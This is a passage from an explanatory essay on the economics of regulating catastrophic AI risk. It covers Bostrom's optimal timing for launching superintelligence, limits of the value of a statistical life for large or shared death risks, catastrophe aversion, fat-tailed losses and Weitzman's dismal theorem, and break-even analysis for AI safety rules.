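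A society can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Waiting has a cost, because about one person in 40 dies each year before seeing the benefit. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *k* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. In the version without discounting, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *k*)

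If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, this comes to about 18.6%. Society should launch at once if the risk is already below that level, and otherwise wait until it is. The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
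| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waits are short when safety work progresses very quickly, because the risk soon falls far enough. They can also be short when it progresses very slowly, because waiting barely reduces the risk. In the first row, people should accept even an 80% chance of dying at once.

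These results depend heavily on both the discount rate and the assumed lifespan. Discounting future years of life at 3% a year lowers the 97% cut-off to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are so far away that they barely count. With an initial risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best policy then switches from launching now to never launching. Without discounting, if the initial risk is 20% and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the best wait is 8 months when a successful launch gives people 1,400 years of life, but nearly 11 years when it gives them 60.

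People of different ages should also want different launch dates. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, an 80-year-old with eight years left should favour launching once the risk is below 54%, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should wait until it is about 13%. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst-off, many of whom are old or ill, favours an earlier launch.

Bostrom concludes that in many scenarios the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause before releasing it, because researchers would probably make faster progress on safety once they had the finished system to study. In one of these scenarios, where the system already exists, the best pause is 1.3 years if the risk is 20% and under four months if it is 5%. Safety tests can work better than a fixed launch date, because society can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer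 if it fails. But Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could increase the danger. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or computing power might build up during the pause and make AI progress more abrupt when it ended.

### Objections to the gamble

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, which Bostrom's earlier work treated as central. Bostrom states the restriction openly, but Haggstrom fears that policymakers will treat the result as advice. In a discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this point of view all things considered, and was examining it as one part of a more complicated ethics.

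Leaving out future people can't be the whole problem, because Jones's main case and the $517 billion in Shulman and Thornley's argument also leave them out. Jones, Shulman and Thornley still favour large spending on safety, while Bostrom often favours an early launch. The main difference is that safety costs money in their calculations, whereas in Bostrom's it delays AI, and people die during the delay. A measure that made AI safer without delaying it would be justified under both approaches. Counting future people would strengthen the case for waiting, since a delay of a few years wouldn't harm them but extinction would prevent them from ever living.

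Haggstrom also doubts that people want what the model assumes. Most people would probably not accept a 95% chance, or even a 1% chance, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom's main calculation treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40 years. In a later version, the value of extra years diminishes, but only mildly, and the waiting times change little. The VSL doesn't measure how people feel about such a gamble, because it is estimated from tiny risks, and people demand far more compensation per unit of risk when the chance of death is large.

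Haggstrom's last objection is that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody launches superintelligence. A company that launches it accepts the risk for 8 billion people, including 20-year-olds who would have done better to wait, whereas the patient in Bostrom's comparison to risky surgery accepts the risk only for themselves.

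## Why the price fails for large or shared risks of death

The VSL is the rate at which people trade small amounts of money for small reductions in their risk of death, such as EPA's $100 for a reduction of 1 in 100,000. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000, which is more than most people could pay within a year, since the average American consumes only about $56,000. People won't keep buying safety at the same rate, because each further $100 comes out of a smaller budget and is harder to give up.

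The same problem appears when an analyst multiplies the VSL by a whole population. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, calculate that the lives of everyone in the United States are worth about $3,000 trillion at the VSL American regulators use, roughly four times the present value of the country's GDP over the next 40 years. Herzog's figure of $72 quadrillion for the whole world has the same flaw.

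### Paying to remove a risk

Jones measures the satisfaction a person gets from a year's consumption *c* with a formula that levels off as they get richer:

*u(c)* = *ū* − 1/*c*

The constant *ū* is the ceiling. Current consumption counts as 1, and death as zero satisfaction. At that level of consumption, a small increase adds an equal amount of satisfaction. So if a life is worth *v* = 180 years of consumption, the person's remaining years, including this one, are worth 180 units of satisfaction.

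Suppose the person has a probability *p* of dying at the start of the year, and can remove this risk by giving up a share *x* of the year's consumption. The most they would pay is the *x* that makes both choices equally good:

*v* + 1 − 1/(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*) × *v*, which gives *x* = *pv* ÷ (1 + *pv*)

Multiplying the risk by the VSL gives *pv* instead. The two amounts are close at a risk of 0.1%, where the person would pay 15% of a year's consumption and this rule gives 18%. At a 1% risk they would pay 64%, while the rule gives 180%, and at 10% they would pay 95%, while the rule gives 1,800%. In dollars, a person would pay about $36,000 to remove a 1% risk, which is $3.6 million per statistical life instead of $10 million.

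Martin and Pindyck suggest that somebody might pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death, but most people don't have that much money. In a study that Martin and Pindyck cite, Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour used data on the health spending and insurance of about 8,000 people and found a VSL of $8.4 million but a willingness to pay of only $447,000 to avoid certain death.

The linear rule is more accurate if people can spread the payments out. With 40 years left and no discounting, the 1 in the denominator becomes 40. To remove a 1% risk, a person would give up 4.3% of consumption every year, or 1.72 years' consumption in total, close to the 1.8 years under the linear rule. To remove a 10% risk, they would give up 31% a year, or 12.4 years' consumption in total, compared with 18 under the linear rule.

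The error also depends much more on how much a policy changes the risk than on how large the risk was to begin with. Shulman and Thornley estimate that, over a decade, an American is about ten times as likely to die in a nuclear, pandemic or AI catastrophe as in a car accident. But on their cautious assumptions, their package of measures lowers the risk of dying in such a catastrophe by only about 0.055 percentage points. For a change that small, the linear rule overstates what people would pay by a tenth at most.

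A very high risk can raise the VSL. Someone with a 50% chance of dying this year would pay about twice the usual rate for a small reduction in that risk, because the money they keep is useful only if they live. Economists call this the "dead anyway" effect.

### Accepting a risk for money

Now suppose that the person bears the risk and receives extra consumption *y* this year if they survive. The least they would accept is the *y* that leaves them as well off as before:

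(1 − *p*) × (*v* + 1 − 1/(1 + *y*)) = *v*, which gives *y* = *pv* ÷ (1 − *p* × (1 + *v*))

| Risk of death | Linear rule | Most they would pay | Least they would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 47% | 947% |
| 1% | 180% | 64% | No finite sum |
| 10% | 1,800% | 95% | No finite sum |

All amounts are shares of one year's consumption. This year's satisfaction can rise by only one unit before it reaches the ceiling, so money can raise the value of the person's life from 180 units to at most 181. Once the risk of death reaches 1/(1 + *v*), or about 0.55%, no amount of money can make up for it.

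A permanent gain raises this limit, because each of the 40 remaining years can improve by up to one unit. A lifelong 4.8% increase in consumption would compensate for a 1% risk of death, and a lifelong doubling would compensate for a 10% risk. No amount of money is enough for a risk above 40 ÷ (40 + 180), or about 18%.

The limit depends on the formula because it comes from the ceiling on satisfaction. If every doubling of consumption added the same amount of satisfaction, there would be no ceiling, and some finite sum would in theory always be enough to compensate for the risk. But for a 10% risk and a single year's payment, that sum would be about 485 million years' worth of consumption. These calculations also assume that people place no value on money left after they die. People who care about their heirs might accept a larger risk for money, but this would not apply to extinction, which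 would leave no heirs.

### Who has to pay whom

An analyst should ask what people would pay to avoid a risk if a company has the right to impose it, because they would have to pay the company to stop. If people have the right to be free of the risk, the company has to pay them, so the analyst should ask how much they would accept.

Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone it affects, and would otherwise earn its owner the equivalent of half those people's consumption every year. They would give up at most 31% of their consumption to prevent the launch, so the owner would reject their offer. But they would agree to the launch only if their consumption were doubled, which the owner couldn't afford. The system therefore goes ahead only if the owner has the right to launch it without the public's consent.

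Regulators seldom have to choose between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, because the two amounts are nearly identical for a risk of 1 in 100,000. For larger risks, the case for using willingness to accept seems strong when people have not agreed to the danger. Willingness to pay can't exceed what people own, so using it puts the lowest price on endangering the poorest bystanders. The usual defence of cost-benefit analysis is that the winners could compensate the losers. This defence also fails above the limit, because no payment would be large enough, even in theory.

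A right to compensation for being put at risk is weaker than a right to veto any risk, so it would not stop everyone from driving. Most drivers impose so small a risk on any one stranger that people would accept modest sums for it. An AI system that cured diseases could also compensate people with extra years of life instead of money, which is why much larger risks are acceptable in Bostrom's calculations.

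### A thousand deaths at once

The VSL gives the same price whether people die together or separately. At $14.2 million per death, a thousand separate deaths and one event that kills a thousand people both come to $14.2 billion. Many people would expect the public to fear the single event more.

*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe aversion as a preference, between two risks with the same expected number of deaths, for the one whose death toll varies less. The American president and vice president travel separately for this reason. If each plane has a probability *p* of crashing, the probability that both die is *p* if they fly together and *p*² if they fly separately. The expected number of deaths is 2*p* either way. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four should take the same plane, since that nearly eliminates the chance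 that some of them will have to mourn the others.

Most of the experiments favour Schelling's view. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 show people preferring the more catastrophic risk, three show the opposite and three are mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, 67% of respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident, and 20% thought the opposite. In one of Rheinberger's own experiments, on road safety, the estimates imply that an accident killing six people counts about as much as 4.5 separate deaths.

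The answers depend heavily on wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble in an epidemic threatening 600 lives. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain outcome. People also seem to fear some hazards more than others, and a study of nuclear accidents did find catastrophe aversion. Later experiments in *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations* again found that people tended to gamble when a rescue could end in several deaths.

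All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people, so they are poor evidence about disasters that could kill millions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein would give priority to preventing the first, because losing most of a country's population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. That is a good reason to count the collapse of hospitals, government and food supplies as extra harm, but a weaker reason to put a higher price on each death in every large accident. A regulator who counted deaths in large accidents double would pay as much to prevent one accident killing 1,000 people as to prevent 2,000 separate deaths, and more people would die as a result.

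Catastrophe aversion can also conflict with fairness. In one experiment, 53 participants considered a disease threatening 100 islanders. A health officer could give everyone a 10% risk of death, or give half of them 5% and the other half 15%. Ten people die on average either way, but the unequal option makes the toll slightly more predictable. All but one participant chose equal risks. Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that avoiding catastrophes and equalizing risks always conflict when people's risks are independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017), Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich point out that risks are rarely independent in real catastrophes, and extend the result to linked risks.

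AI risks may be linked because many people use the same model. Suppose 1,000 people rely on one system with a 1% chance of a fault that kills all its users. If they used ten independent systems, with 100 users each and the same chance of such a fault, each person's risk would still be 1% and the expected number of deaths would still be ten. The chance of losing all 1,000 would fall to almost zero, but the chance of losing at least 100 would rise from 1% to nearly 10%. The VSL gives no reason to prefer either arrangement.

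### Catastrophes that destroy lives and output

A serious AI accident might kill people and also damage the economy. An analyst can't simply price the two harms separately and add them up, as Martin and Pindyck show in a model of pandemics and economic disasters. They set the VSL at seven times lifetime consumption, near the middle of the published range. With the same satisfaction formula as before, an event that kills 5% of people, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu, is then as bad as a cut in everyone's consumption of

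7 × 5% ÷ (1 + 7 × 5%) = 26%

In their lower-risk scenario, a pandemic arrives every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population, while an economic disaster arrives about every 13 years and cuts consumption by 12%. Society would permanently give up about 10% of its consumption to eliminate the pandemics, and 23% to eliminate the economic disasters. It would give up less than 31% to eliminate both, although the two separate figures add up to 33%.

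Each danger also makes the other more important to prevent. About 40% of what people would pay to prevent pandemics is due to the threat of economic disasters, which could leave them poorer and make any further loss harder to bear. The model assumes that a pandemic doesn't reduce the survivors' consumption, but the researchers acknowledge that Covid-19 did.

They also concede that adding up individual VSLs overstates what a society would pay to save large numbers of lives. But the case for spending more on pandemics holds even if the VSL is cut from seven times lifetime consumption to two or three. Willingness to pay would still be 4% to 9% of consumption, or $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year for the United States in 2018, when the entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion.

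### Choosing which catastrophes to prevent

A government that faces several catastrophes has to assess them together. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine two that would each halve future consumption. People would give up to 40% of their consumption to avert one and up to 60% to avert both. If averting each costs 35%, each project is worth doing when judged alone. But after the government has averted one, people would give up only a third of what they have left to avert the other. That is less than the 35% cost, so the best policy is to avert exactly one.

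If only one catastrophe had threatened, averting it would have been worth just 33%, and the government should have done nothing about it. Considering a danger in isolation can therefore make prevention seem more or less worthwhile than it is.

Starting with the best single project doesn't solve the problem. In another example with three catastrophes, averting the first costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption. Averting each of the other two costs 20% and is worth 37.5%. If the government can avert only one, the first is the best choice, but the best policy overall is to avert the other two and accept the first.

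Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to seven real dangers, using what they call rough numbers. Each is worth averting when considered alone. With the satisfaction formula used above, the government should avert a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. If people are more averse to large losses, it should avert the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

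The list does not include AI, but the same logic would apply to it. Under the first set of numbers, a government that averts the five recommended catastrophes should take on another project only if its benefit is at least 1.45 times its cost, with both measured in satisfaction. A small AI safety budget would hardly affect the case for the other projects, but those projects would still raise the benefit-cost ratio that AI safety spending has to reach.

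### Deaths in rich and poor countries

An income-based VSL puts a lower price on deaths in poor countries. If the VSL is proportional to income, as the OECD recommends, it is $425,000 in a country with a twentieth of American income, compared with $8.5 million in the United States. Martin and Pindyck cite estimates that 10% more income raises the VSL by only 5% to 6% (an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6). Those estimates would put the poorer country's figure at $1.4 million to $1.9 million, three or four times as much.

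We can't use the satisfaction formula to settle which is right. With 40 years of life left and a life worth 180 years of consumption, satisfaction falls to zero, the value assigned to death, at about $10,000 of consumption a year. Taken literally, the formula implies that billions of people would be better off dead, which is absurd. Martin and Pindyck avoid the problem by giving everyone the same consumption, and warn that their approach would not suit comparisons between countries. They also cite Córdoba and Ripoll, whose more flexible model of preferences gives a higher value of life than the standard model in poor countries but not in rich ones.

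Suppose a $100 million safety test for an AI system would avert 100 deaths. Those deaths are valued at $850 million in the United States but only $42.5 million in a poorer country, so the test is worth its cost only in the United States. A company that followed this reasoning would try out its riskiest systems in poorer countries.

The lower figure is defensible when the people at risk would pay for the test themselves. They might prefer to spend the money on food or vaccines, which could save more lives. That argument fails if the company's foreign shareholders would pay, because the money would not otherwise go to the people at risk.

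A single global value would remove the difference. At the OECD's world average of $2.7 million, the 100 deaths are worth $270 million in either country, and the test passes in both. But a rule costing $5 million per death averted would now fail in the United States, where people are willing to pay for it. A poor country that used the global value for its own spending might also buy expensive AI safety before cheaper health care.

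Welfare weights count a dollar for more when a poorer person receives or pays it. If doubling anyone's consumption adds the same satisfaction, a dollar in the poorer country counts 20 times as much as an American one, and the $425,000 becomes $8.5 million. The test then passes if American shareholders pay for it, but still fails if the people at risk pay, because the weight then multiplies the costs and benefits equally.

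The size of the weights is also a judgement. With the formula *ū* − 1/*c*, a dollar in the poorer country counts 400 times as much as one in the United States, and a death there is valued at $170 million, 20 times the American figure.

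## Catastrophes with no clear upper limit

An analyst may know roughly how often serious AI accidents happen without knowing how bad the worst one could be. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people, and that the chance of such an event killing more than *x* people is

(*x* ÷ 50)^(−*k*)

The number *k* measures how quickly larger events become rarer. A death toll ten times as high is 100 times less likely when *k* is 2, 10 times less likely when *k* is 1, and about three times less likely when *k* is 0.5.

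To find the average toll, take the 50 deaths that every event causes and add, for each further death, the chance that the toll gets that high. An integral does the adding, and it stops at 8 billion because nobody would be left to kill:

average deaths per event = 50 + ∫ (*x* ÷ 50)^(−*k*) d*x*, from *x* = 50 to *x* = 8 billion

For *k* = 2, this is 50 + 50 × (1 − 50 ÷ 8 billion) ≈ 100

For *k* = 1, it is 50 + 50 × ln(8 billion ÷ 50) ≈ 995

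For *k* = 0.5, it is 50 + 100 × (√(8 billion ÷ 50) − 1) ≈ 1.26 million

Multiplying by the 1% chance of an event gives the expected deaths per year.

| *k* | Median deaths per event | Average deaths per event | Expected deaths per year | Value at $10m per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71 | 100 | 1 | $10m |
| 1 | 100 | 995 | 10 | $99m |
| 0.5 | 200 | 1.26 million | 12,600 | $126bn |

A typical event is fairly similar in all three cases, but the value of preventing it differs by a factor of more than 12,000. If a rule costs $1 billion a year and prevents a tenth of these events, the threshold value of life is about $10 billion when *k* is 2, $1 billion when *k* is 1, and $790,000 when *k* is 0.5. The rule therefore fails at every official VSL when *k* is 2 or 1, but passes at every one when *k* is 0.5.

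A distribution is fat-tailed if very large events are common enough to dominate the average, as they do when *k* is 0.5. Half of the $126 billion then comes from a roughly 1 in 1.3 million chance each year that an event kills everybody.

Decades of ordinary incident reports would not be enough to determine *k*. There is a 61% chance that 50 years would pass without an event of this kind. Even when *k* is 0.5, nine events in ten kill fewer than 5,000 people, so the first few would reveal little about the largest. A statistician would need about a dozen events, which would take some 1,200 years, to have an 80% chance of telling a *k* of 0.5 from a *k* of 1. Records of smaller accidents are easier to collect, but they help only if the same *k* applies to a faulty medical chatbot and an engineered pandemic, and there is no good reason to think it does. Even a small error in *k* matters, because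 expected deaths fall from 12,600 a year to 2,400 if *k* is 0.6 instead of 0.5.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have argued about this problem mostly in connection with climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman derived a "dismal theorem", in which the expected loss from a catastrophe can grow without limit.

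Suppose that the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, so that extreme falls are very rare. An analyst has to estimate the curve's width from limited observations and allow for the chance that it is wider than it looks. Averaging over the possible widths fattens the tail. The likelihood that consumption falls to exp(−*z*) of its present level then shrinks only like *z*^(−*m*) as *z* grows. More data and more prior knowledge make *m* larger, but no finite amount makes the tail as thin as the original bell curve's.

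An extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they become. In the standard formula, its value is *c*^(−*γ*), where *c* is consumption as a share of today's level and *γ* is the curvature of utility, as in Jones's model. When *γ* is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people left with 1% of today's consumption. As consumption approaches zero, the value rises without limit.

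Finally, multiply the likelihood of each fall by the value of an extra dollar after it:

*z*^(−*m*) × exp(*γz*)

However large *m* is, the second term eventually grows faster than the first one shrinks. When *γ* is 2 and *m* is 10, the product is about 0.002 at *z* = 5 but 23,000 at *z* = 20. The sum of this product over all possible falls is infinite. Pindyck (2010) points out in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that, taken literally, this means society should sacrifice close to 100% of GDP to reduce the risk.

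At *z* = 20, the average American would have about a hundredth of a cent a year to live on. The infinity therefore comes from placing an ever higher value on money for people who would already be dead.

Weitzman avoids this with a floor, a level of consumption below which people die and their satisfaction is zero. The floor depends on *λ*, the value of survival measured in years of consumption. When *γ* is 2,

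floor = 1 ÷ (1 + *λ*)

Weitzman takes the ordinary VSL to be about 100 years of consumption, which puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption. But the catastrophe here would destroy civilisation, so *λ* should represent the value of civilisation per person, which is presumably much higher. If *λ* is 1,000, the floor is 0.1%, and an extra dollar just above it is worth about 100 times as much as one just above the old floor.

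With a floor, the expected loss is finite, but it grows without limit as *λ* does. Weitzman calculates that if *λ* is 1,000, people would give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If *λ* is 100, the same formula gives 33%. Nobody has a good way to choose between these two values.

### The replies

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed that a fat tail alone does not make the loss infinite. If the chance of consumption falling below a small share *c* of today's level is proportional to *c*^*a*, the expected value of an extra dollar is finite as long as *γ* is less than *a*. To estimate *a*, Nordhaus used output figures for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, in which output per head fell by more than half over a decade in 1.1% of cases. Estimates from these and similar data ranged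 from about 2.3 to 4.5, and Nordhaus concluded that the tail was too thin for the theorem to apply.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus calculates that if *a* is 3, *γ* would have to be at least 4 for the loss to be infinite. The correct cut-off appears to be 3, because *a* describes cumulative probabilities and Nordhaus's condition uses the density, whose exponent is one lower. A *γ* of 3 is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives for the usual estimates. The data also leave out the worst outcomes. No country's records include human extinction, and when a country's economy collapsed, the rest of the world could still trade with it and send aid.

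Nordhaus's objection to the utility formula is more convincing. If the loss from zero consumption is infinite, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of it hitting the Earth has a million zeros after the decimal point. No society behaves this way, and it is hard to see why one should.

Pindyck agrees that an extra dollar can't be infinitely valuable, and shows that once its value has a limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. Pindyck compares two distributions for global warming. Both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 10°C is 4.1% in the fat-tailed distribution and 0.7% in the thin-tailed one. Pindyck assumes that *γ* is 2 and that a temperature rise of *T* degrees reduces consumption to 1 ÷ (1 + *T*) of its present level.

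| Warming at which an extra dollar stops gaining value | Expected value, fat tail | Expected value, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 15°C | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| No limit | Infinite | 13.0 |

The figures follow from Pindyck's formulas, with the value of a dollar today set at 1. The thin-tailed distribution gives the higher figure in the first row because it puts more weight on moderately bad outcomes, such as warming of 2°C or 3°C. The choice of limit therefore matters as much as the shape of the tail.

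Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, also object that Weitzman's calculation gives the value of securing one small extra unit of future consumption, whereas a government has to decide how much to spend in total. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that people will have nothing in the future, and they can safely set some consumption aside. The first dollar they save is infinitely valuable, since it might be all they have. But once they have saved something, they can no longer end up with nothing, so the next dollar is worth much less. If *γ* is 2 and they don't discount the future, they should save only about 0.6% of their present consumption.

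This objection works only if the savings are safe. In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) replies that governments can't send consumption into the future with certainty when the climate is at risk. If spending only changes the odds, and the tail stays fat enough however much they spend, the infinity returns. The objection is weaker still for extinction caused by AI, because savings are useless if nobody is alive to use them.

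Millner is more critical of the theorem's statistics. Weitzman's fat tail depends on what the analyst assumes about the width of the curve before seeing any data, and another standard way of representing ignorance produces a thin tail. But even without a fat tail, any positive chance of zero consumption makes the expected loss infinite if *γ* is 1 or more, so the real problem is how much weight to give the worst outcome.

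These replies undermine the infinite loss, since it depends on a utility formula that nobody should trust near zero. The warning about cutting off the tail still holds, because stopping at the worst disaster in the data, or setting *λ* at 100 for convenience, can determine the answer. Weitzman (2011) was more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the technicalities. Pindyck also thinks extreme outcomes should be central to policy, and that society should act without waiting for a complicated analysis if a threat is close to existential, reasonably likely and possible to reduce.

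AI appears only briefly in this debate. Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" among possible catastrophes, and Nordhaus mentions "robotic enslavement". Weitzman considers climate change much more worrying than the other dangers he lists, partly because past collisions show how rare large asteroid strikes are. Advanced AI has no comparable record, so in that respect it looks more like climate change than like asteroids.

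### Where the infinity enters

If the analyst counts only people who are alive now, multiplying deaths by the VSL gives a finite loss. Even if every event in the first example killed everyone, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths a year, or $800 trillion at $10 million each. People could never pay that much, but because the loss is finite, a rule can still cost more than it is worth. For example, a rule that costs $1 trillion and lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in a billion averts eight expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive now. That is $125 billion per death averted, which is more than any plausible VSL.

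The loss can become infinite in two ways. Under the utility formula, each person's loss grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The total can also grow without limit if it includes people who haven't been born. If 10 quadrillion people could live in the future, the threshold for the $1 trillion rule falls to $100,000 and the rule passes easily. As the number of lives at stake grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero, and every rule that lowers the risk passes if society can afford it.

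Cost-benefit analysis gives no answer when the possible loss is infinite. A 1% chance and a 0.5% chance of an infinite loss both have an infinite expected loss, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much the lower risk is worth. The rule passes only in the sense that its benefits exceed its costs for any finite loss that is large enough.

Whether future people make the loss infinite depends on discounting. A steady population of 8 billion, in which everyone lives to 80, has 100 million births a year. At a discount rate of 3%, one of the two that American agencies use, all future births count as 3.3 billion lives, fewer than the number of people alive today. At 1% they count as 10 billion, and at 0.1% as 100 billion. The total is infinite only if the analyst doesn't discount at all and assumes humanity would otherwise last forever, or if the population grows at least as fast as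 the discount rate.

Shulman and Thornley think that arguments from future generations demand too much for a democratic government to use. If extinction is an overwhelming loss because of the people who would never exist, people alive now should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in the risk, and most voters would refuse. This practical objection doesn't show that future people don't matter.

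The way an analyst adds up people's satisfaction also matters. Weitzman's formula follows the average person, so a world where a few survivors live in misery is as bad as one where billions do. Millner prefers a formula that depends on the size of the population:

social welfare = number of people × (average satisfaction − *α*)

Here *α* is the level of satisfaction a new person needs for their existence to make the world better. If nobody is alive, the total is zero instead of minus infinity. The loss from extinction is then only the welfare people would otherwise have had, though this is still unlimited if the number of future people is unlimited.

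### When the benefits are infinite too

The same reasoning can support having no regulation. Suppose advanced AI might create an unlimited number of happy lives, or make people richer without limit. When *γ* is 1, satisfaction keeps rising without limit as consumption grows, so people would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty for a chance at infinite consumption. A rule with even a tiny chance of preventing that future would have an infinite expected loss, and no number of lives saved among people now alive could justify it.

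An analyst who allows both kinds of infinity cannot make a usable comparison. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023) describe a general form of this problem in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*. If the future contains infinite value, many theories seem to imply that no available action is better than any other.

Replacing the infinity with a very large number gives an answer, but the answer depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can estimate either to within a factor of two. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in a million but adds a 2-in-a-million chance that humanity never builds the AI that would have produced the vast future. Both effects involve the same future, so the rule does more harm than good. Swapping the two probabilities would reverse that result. The VSL, the lost output and all ordinary deaths are too small to matter.

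It would be inconsistent to cite unlimited losses in favour of strict rules while treating the benefits of AI as ordinary economic growth, or the reverse. Someone can believe that AI could kill everyone without believing that it could create a limitless paradise. But if they count the future people whom AI would prevent from existing, they should also count those whom a rule would prevent from existing.

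### Limiting the stakes

One way to avoid these results is to put both a floor and a ceiling on utility. Millner adds a constant *ν* to consumption inside the utility formula, which keeps the loss finite even when consumption is zero. In his example, with a very fat tail and a *γ* of 4, raising *ν* from 0.001 to 1 reduces the value of securing an extra unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Raising *ν* above 1 makes little further difference. Bounded utility also prevents outcomes with a small enough probability from reversing the ranking of two policies when one is strictly better than the other.

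Someone still has to choose the limits, and limits on each person's loss may not keep the total loss finite. Millner constructs a population in which everyone's utility is bounded but the total loss is infinite, because a very small number of people are extremely averse to risk.

Limiting the total loss solves that problem but makes each additional death count for less. Suppose a regulator scores a disaster that kills *n* billion people as *n* ÷ (1 + *n*), which never exceeds 1. A billion deaths score 0.5 and 8 billion score 0.89. The regulator would then prefer a 50% chance of killing everyone, which scores 0.44, to the certainty of a billion deaths. The gamble kills 4 billion people on average, so few people would want their government to choose it.

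### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Another approach is to treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. People do something like this when they get into a car without thinking about every possible accident. It also solves the asteroid problem, since nobody has to spend $10 trillion to prevent a disaster that will almost certainly never happen.

The result can depend heavily on the cut-off. In the first example, with a *k* of 0.5, the expected loss falls from $126 billion to $50 billion if we ignore the largest events, which together have less than a 1-in-a-million chance of happening each year. Raising the cut-off to 1 in 100,000 reduces it to $5 billion. Weitzman objects that there is no good reason to set a small, uncertain probability to exactly zero.

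With a cut-off, the result also depends on how an analyst divides up the risks. Suppose that 1,000 AI products each have a 1-in-2-million chance per year of killing a million people. Each risk is below a cut-off of 1 in a million, so a regulator assessing the products separately would ignore all of them. Together they cause 500 expected deaths a year, which amount to $5 billion at $10 million per death.

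Applying the cut-off to a rule's effect on the risk would be worse. Many estimates of extinction risk from AI are 1% or more, far too high to ignore, but a single rule might lower that risk by only 1 in a million. With 8 billion people at risk, that rule would still avert 8,000 expected deaths, a benefit worth $80 billion. If regulators ignored every change that small, they could reject thousands of worthwhile rules one at a time and never reduce the risk.

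## Deciding when the probability is unknown

A regulator who can't estimate how likely a disaster is can still work out how likely it would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost. This is called break-even analysis. Circular A-4, the White House manual, recommends it when an agency can't put a figure on an important benefit. Under the manual, the result informs the agency's judgement but doesn't settle the decision.

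Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent an AI disaster that would kill a million people. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $10 trillion, so the rule breaks even if it removes a yearly risk of 0.01%. Few rules would remove all of the risk, which gives

break-even risk = cost ÷ (VSL × deaths × share of the risk removed)

| Share of the risk removed | VSL $2.4m | VSL $10m | VSL $14.2m |
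|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.042% | 0.01% | 0.007% |
| Half | 0.083% | 0.02% | 0.014% |
| A tenth | 0.42% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| A hundredth | 4.2% | 1% | 0.7% |

Switching from the British VSL to the American transport figure changes the answer by a factor of six. Varying the assumed effectiveness of the rule changes it by a factor of 100, and estimates of effectiveness are mostly guesswork for catastrophic AI risks.

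The method works well when the break-even risk is very low or very high. Most people would adopt a rule that broke even at a risk of 1 in a billion and reject one that needed a risk of 60%. In between, somebody has to judge whether the real risk is above the break-even level. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, consider it meaningless to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction. But a government that values a life at $10 million and rejects the rule in the top row as a waste of money is implicitly estimating that the yearly risk is below 0.01%.

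### The airport scanner rule

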